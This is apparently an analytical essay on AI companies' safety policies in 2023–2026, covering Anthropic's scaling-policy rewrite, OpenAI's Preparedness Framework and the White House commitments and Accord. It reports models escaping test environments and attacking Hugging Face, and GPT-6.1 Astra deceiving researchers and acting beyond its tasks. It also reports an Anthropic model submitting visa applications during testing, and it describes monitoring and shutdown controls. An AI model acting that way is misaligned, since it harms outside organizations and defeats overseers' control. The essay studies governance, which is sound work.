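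### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said that parts of the original policy had worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it had developed better filters for dangerous requests and answers at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic also credited such frameworks with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

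It gave three reasons for the rewrite:

1. **The tests were ambiguous.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish more powerful models are available.
2. **Governments had not acted.** The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to require safeguards as well. Instead, politicians had turned toward competition and growth.
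3. **The higher levels might be impossible to meet alone.** RAND, a research institute, has described a security level that would stop the most capable state hackers. Its report said that this was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

All three rest on an argument about competition. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

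The first reason does little to support the change, because Anthropic had dealt with ambiguous results by applying the stricter safeguards and could have kept doing so. The third reason is stronger, because a promise that nobody can keep will be broken or quietly reinterpreted. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would easily comply, but that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy.

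The argument about competition depends on whether one company's pause would make the world less safe, which it might if the others ignored it. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the rest, and if they all accept it, none will pause. President Grant similarly refused to continue his civil-service examinations alone.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had dropped its defining safety promise. Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break the pause clause by replacing it. It had always called the policy a "living document", it published the new version, and it says it made the change before its models reached the higher levels.

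A promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that to happen. People had also relied on the promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Those who joined because of the pause clause now work for a company without one. The policy let the company make amendments, which gave them some warning, but few people would take a promise to update the policy as the company learned to mean that it might drop the central commitment.

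GovAI, an AI governance research center, cautiously sides with the company in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It values the roadmap and the risk reports, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return, and its final verdict depends on how Anthropic and the others behave.

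Anthropic can also describe a danger frankly in a risk report and still go ahead. The 2023 policy required it to stop training if safeguards were missing, while the new policy requires it to explain why it is continuing.

### Complaints from inside the company

Anthropic's employees are better placed than anyone else to notice a breach, and the company promises them a way to report one, anonymously if they wish. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The company must investigate, correct what it finds and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it does not have to tell the public.

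In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded version of these procedures, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. It has promised to protect people who report violations and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. A clerk who complained about his chief in 1897 had no such promise. But the board's quarterly updates are private, so outsiders can't tell how many complaints there have been or what happened to them.

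### METR's reviews of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covered the dangers of automated research and of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR reviewed both parts.

METR published its review of the report's misalignment section in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Material missing from the public version also made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

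The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on November 5. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models that existed on July 15, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the automated-research threshold already.

One way to cross that threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years' normal progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold a year in effective compute, that means an 81-fold improvement in a year. In its public report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, which would be about a 76-fold improvement in the ninefold example. Most of the researchers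 involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had revised the definition on July 8, one week before the date METR was assessing. The new definition excluded cases where progress is steady or slowing overall but would have been far slower without AI. The company said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not indicate. The revision may not have affected the result, but it made the threshold harder to cross when the models were very close to it.

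METR's work is the strongest outside check on the policy so far. METR saw private data, publicly disagreed with the company and explained which of its conclusions depended on withheld material. Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could only give an opinion, and the policy does not oblige the company to act on a bad review.

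### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that fall, and its filings with the US securities regulator became an unexpected source of news about the policy. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph:

- **October 26.** Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened.
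- **November 2.** It added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the automated-research threshold.
- **November 10.** It announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

Anthropic based this last statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from existing models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

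Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, which gave Anthropic a reason to be candid in the filing that the policy itself does not provide.

Declaring the threshold met should trigger the work listed in Anthropic's own column, such as the central logs and the security research. It is less clear whether the other duties apply, because the appendix on competitors and the rule on outside reviews both refer to highly capable models, and Anthropic had not said that any existing model was one. The first part of the appendix also covers a model that the company will "imminently develop", but only if no competitor is close behind.

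### The pauses of November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several delays. News reports tended to merge them, but they were separate measures:

- **Training.** Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.
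- **General release.** It paused the release of new frontier models to the public until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous use.
- **Internal use.** It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on the last two but applies the six weeks to the public release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph of Amodei's essay in which he says the six weeks apply to pretraining.

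The evidence suggests that Anthropic chose to pause, though its policy did not require it. Amodei described the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral" and said the training delay was proactive and did not follow any safety or security incident. The appendix would have required a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors were being careful. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to claim a secure lead.

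The release pause is a slightly closer case, because Anthropic has promised to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the first generation. If a new model would have weakened that protection, the promise could have prevented its release. But Amodei complained that the filters fell short of what the company believes "more capable models require", which sounds like a new and higher standard. Version 3.1 had already made clear that the company could pause whenever it thought that was right.

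A voluntary pause is evidence more about the people in charge than about the rule. They were willing to give up time in a close race nine months after removing the clause that might have required it. In January they can decide that the safeguards are good enough or extend the delay, and outsiders have no written standard for judging that decision.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the announcement also included plans for legislation and the transfer of more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Still, the rise gives no support to the idea that shareholders will punish any delay.

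### The five questions

1. **Who wrote the rule?** Anthropic wrote all nine versions. It also keeps the policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws such as California's, so a legal duty to follow those documents does not automatically extend to the policy.
2. **Whom does it bind?** It is supposed to restrain the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also make the final decision on whether a risk is acceptable. The officer interprets the policy, proposes amendments to it and receives complaints about breaches. The board and the Trust have to approve a risk report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the same risk anyway.
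3. **Who can punish a breach?** Anthropic can discipline its own staff, and the board can act against executives. About once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but it does not judge whether the decisions were safe, and it cannot impose a penalty.
4. **Who can repeal it, and at what cost?** The board can, after consulting the Trust. The company may publish a new version on the very day it takes effect, with none of the public comment that slowed the repeal of the 2024 civil-service guarantee. The cost is mainly to Anthropic's reputation. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, according to Nolan, although their complaint was that it was speeding up the race toward self-improving AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that more than 1,000 people have signed a statement condemning its risk-taking, which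 their own organization, the Center for AI Safety, led. It came out the day before the share sale, which still raised more than $81 billion.
5. **What happened when the rule became costly to keep?** Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard, after narrowing one part of it, and built safeguards that it might otherwise have built later or not at all. It did not wait to find out whether it could keep the pause clause at the higher levels. The clause lasted 29 months.

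## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023–2026

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework still contained a pause clause in August 2026, six months after Anthropic dropped its own. OpenAI had to decide that August what the clause required, because a model it was about to release seemed to have reached the highest threshold.

### High and Critical

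The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for each of three abilities:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human help |
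| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

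The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, the requirement starts during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version describes controls for High models but leaves the Critical standard for later, much as Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined.

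*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. A very high threshold delays the duty to halt.

### From test to decision

A model passes through four stages:

1. **Evaluation.** OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. **Recommendation.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed one, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, more tests or stronger protection.
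3. **Decision.** The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.
4. **Review.** The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", and the chief executive can release a model without any input from it. The old Civil Service Commission was in a stronger position, because officials needed its list of names to fill most vacancies.

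OpenAI's chief executive or his delegate can also approve amendments to the framework unless the board intervenes. Anthropic's board must approve any new version of its own framework.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report was right, a reorganization would not in itself have broken the framework, because the framework does not specify which team must run the tests.

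### What changed in April 2025

The 2023 version limited the development and release of models based on their level of risk, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It also created the preparedness team and the advisory group. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi thought the framework contained "real and costly commitments" but would work only if OpenAI honored its spirit.

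OpenAI narrowed the framework's scope in 2025. It dropped persuasion as a tracked risk and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and its instructions for model behavior. Fortune (2025) described this as making mandatory disinformation tests voluntary. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, which have no High or Critical thresholds. It said nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

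Other changes are harder to classify. OpenAI used to check its safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. It decided this method was flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately. The new method should reveal more about which protections work, but it gives outsiders no single score to compare with a limit. OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said had played no practical role, and gave less priority to safety drills.

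In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework in use.

### The competitor clause

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI announced that it might do this if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The framework itself also covers a competitor that has developed such a system but not released it.

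OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust the safeguards for that one kind of ability if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

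Suppose OpenAI's filters have to stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 80%. Someone planning an attack would probably use the competitor's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its standard to 85% would add little danger. It could not go down to 75%, because that is below the competitor's level. But if every careful developer had the same clause, they could all lower their standards to just above the least careful developer's.

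The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards do less good when a dangerous model is already available elsewhere, but still slow legitimate users. Requiring a public announcement is also better than letting OpenAI lower its standards quietly. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the first condition, and a competitor's safeguards are hard to measure from outside.

A competitor's conduct can also affect a decision less formally. Whenever the advisory group assesses safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. None of the three conditions applies to that assessment.

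The clause resembles a president's power to exempt positions from the merit rules, which McKinley used in 1899. Both let the rule-maker relax a rule in one area and leave the rest in place, and both require the change to be made public. For a president's exemptions, this happens through the commission's annual report.

OpenAI's clause is worded more narrowly than the president's power to make exceptions. A president could make one whenever he thought good administration called for it, while OpenAI has to confirm what a competitor has done. But Congress had set the terms for the president's exceptions and he could not repeal them, whereas OpenAI set its own terms and its chief executive can approve an amendment that deletes them. Civil-service exemptions were also easier to check. In 1899 reformers could count the exempted jobs and dispute the administration's figure, but outsiders might never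 notice a weaker filter if OpenAI did not announce it.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in either of its August 2026 statements about the model that seemed to have reached the Critical threshold. In November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards among developers. If its competitors adopted comparable safeguards, OpenAI would have no grounds for invoking the clause.

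### Astra and the duty to halt

In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organizations. Shortly afterward, tests of a different model, Astra, showed large gains in hacking ability. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements.

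It is debatable whether the framework required more. The halt applies only to Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as one. For a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, which the company was adding. By September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, the new controls had been in use for weeks. On this reading, OpenAI never had to stop all work on Astra. But the framework set no standard for controls on Critical models, so OpenAI in effect decided for itself when the duty to halt had ended.

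OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still planning the revision when Astra reached it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewriting was under way.

The company also slowed work on other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The framework allowed these pauses but did not clearly require them.

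OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and said that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company used the framework's threshold to explain its stricter treatment of Astra, which is the best evidence that the framework affected what OpenAI did when compliance was expensive. However, the attack on Hugging Face would also have given OpenAI a reason to be stricter, and Astra still went on sale in September as GPT-6 Astra.

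### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the tests, in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

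This was a real sacrifice, because OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the gap lasted only weeks.

The framework permitted the decision but probably did not compel it. OpenAI must show that a High or Critical model will not cause severe harm on its own. One way is to show that the model has very little tendency to deceive, but the framework sets no passing score for this. It also accepts other arguments, for example that human and automated oversight would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access needed to cause harm. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra under tighter monitoring and argued that it had complied.

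The advisory group could have found those safeguards inadequate, which would have made release a much clearer violation of the framework. But the chief executive would still have had the final decision. The shelving therefore shows that in September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were willing to delay a product over deception. It is weaker evidence that the framework would make different leaders do the same.

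### The warnings from employees

The day after OpenAI confirmed the decision, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that months before the attacks, two employees had emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

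杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, summarized the report for Chinese readers. The two employees said OpenAI added no security procedures in response. Staff also said president Greg Brockman and head of information security Dane Stuckey made most of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety and took every report and concern seriously. He said it had internal channels for raising safety concerns and acted promptly on flaws that outside researchers reported. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

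OpenAI had already confirmed part of what worried the two employees. In August it wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. For models at least as capable as its Sol series, it then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all tests involving tools. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm.

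The emails followed earlier complaints of this kind. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

The framework has no clear rule on the monitoring that the employees wanted. Once a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must isolate its computing work and monitor its security logs around the clock. If the model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale use inside the company. But a test may not count as large-scale use, and the framework has no rule on how closely staff must watch a model during testing.

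The framework is clearer about complaints. Any employee can report a possible violation or a problem with how the company applies the framework, and OpenAI promises to track and properly investigate reports of violations. If the emails counted as a report of a violation, the executives had to do more than point to the release schedule. But the employees may have raised a general security concern without mentioning the framework, in which case the promise would not have applied.

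The same version of the framework was in force when the executives prioritized the release schedule and when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so its wording cannot explain why the company acted so differently. The obvious difference is that by the second decision, OpenAI's models had attacked other organizations and the public was watching. OpenAI may have learned from the attacks, in which case its new caution could last. It may also have been responding to the public attention, which will fade.

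### OpenAI's new practices

On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also published a paper. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Such a requirement would fill a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which mainly covers release. But OpenAI presented the document as early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

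OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's safeguards at three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments. When its own staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. When it releases the model to the public, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

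日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection. The work stops automatically if the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

These measures are more specific than anything the 2025 framework requires during research. The framework calls for isolation and monitoring in general terms, but it sets no 35-second limit and does not require offline training, so OpenAI could relax either measure without amending the framework.

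## Safety promises made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety frameworks, but the White House also obtained safety promises from them and their competitors in 2023 and 2026. McKinley's rule on dismissals bound his subordinates, whereas the executives who made these promises answer to their companies' boards, and the president cannot appoint or dismiss them.

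### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight promises:

- to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangers, a practice called red-teaming
- to share information about risks with one another and with governments
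- to protect unreleased model weights
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to develop watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images
- to report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
- to do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- to support work on major problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The Biden White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, it set up no way of monitoring them. The promises remained on paper after the Biden administration left office and President Trump revoked its executive order on AI.

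The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company that trailed its rivals could argue that the commitments did not cover its models. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers, working separately, scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

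The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the commitments.

Companies did best on watermarking, averaging 92%. But half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and many earned these points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

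The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give Palantir, a data-analysis company, no points for this in one part of the study and full marks in another, so the average was either 17% or 23%. At least ten companies scored zero, and eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

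A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Secrecy is harder to justify for programs that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, since people are unlikely to use a program they have never heard of.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show whether a company did something because it had promised to.

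### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six companies that promised a safety framework at the 2024 Seoul summit but had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

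Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, so these are not failing grades in the usual sense. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

They then calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For example, with two equally weighted criteria, a company scoring 80% and 20% would average 50%, and one scoring 10% and 60% would average 35%. A company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 70%.

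The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. Most companies scored zero on having a senior executive dedicated to risk, while Anthropic scored 75%. Appointing such an executive requires no scientific breakthrough, so the other companies could probably do it.

A leading developer might not be able to keep every promise in the combined framework. A company whose models are far from a capability threshold gives up little by promising to pause there, but a company about to reach the threshold could give up much more by making the same promise.

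The grades also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pause clause.

### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues measured what companies promise in their frameworks, while Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done about an earlier set of promises. Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | Strength of its safety framework |
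|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns use different scales, so OpenAI's figures do not mean that it did more than it promised. The companies rank in a similar order in both, perhaps because both studies give higher scores to companies that publish detailed documents.

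A framework can score well even if the company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues mention that Elon Musk's xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published that August, left them out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The draft was not yet a commitment, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but if it had adopted the draft as written, a model it had already released would have exceeded the framework's cyberattack thresholds.

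### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All the companies but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the accord.

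In a passage quoted by Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and auditing:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also make sure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
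2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It oversees the process, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

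OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, and an outside firm already checked regularly whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures. But the Accord's auditor is supposed to judge whether the controls work, which is harder but more useful, because a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still have a filter that fails.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company and open to public checking. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments about who should check whom. But it applies the same four layers to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to OpenAI, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight.

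The Accord created no new legal requirements. It said that turning the measures into "laws or regulations" might eventually make sense, but the companies committed to them regardless. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

The participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". If Sacks is right, the promises are an alternative to regulation. Amodei's remark suggests that they should lead to something stronger. The clause on future laws is compatible with both views.

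### What the signatories have done since

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies met the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement, which names Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
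|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The dates make the promises easier to check, because by January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work, and they have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. Each company also writes its own internal standards, so it can meet the January deadline with weak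 ones.

None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so there was no record yet of companies keeping or missing them. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed or shelved models that fall, but neither decision is evidence that the Accord works, because OpenAI announced its decision the day before the signing and Anthropic said it had acted unilaterally.

### What a president can do to a company

Federal agencies buy AI services, so a president can steer contracts toward or away from a company. The executive branch also licenses exports of advanced chips, which matters especially to Nvidia. A president can praise or embarrass a company in public, and few executives would want to be the one who refused to sign a safety pledge at the White House. A president can also threaten to support legislation, although only Congress can pass it.

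The task force, formed in early October under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used public pressure soon after it began work. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

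A threat of legislation works only if companies believe it. In June 2026 they had some reason to, because two members of Congress, one from each party, had drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law that same week (Khan, 2026), possibly to shape rules it expected to come anyway. But Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, so a threat from him was less convincing than one from a president who wanted them.

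President Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary 30-day window in which companies could let national security agencies examine their AI models with the strongest hacking abilities before release. The government gained no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

A president who dismisses an official for breaking a rule removes that person's power to break it again. If the president instead cancels a company's contract, its chief executive stays in the job and still decides what the safety framework requires. The government also loses the use of the company's models, which gives the president a reason to hesitate.

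A president can also use contracts and export licenses for aims unrelated to safety, for example by rewarding a company for releasing a model sooner. Basu summarizes the terms of the Accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Presidents also had mixed motives about the merit rules, but a president who wanted to enforce a rule against an officer he could remove did not need the officer's consent.

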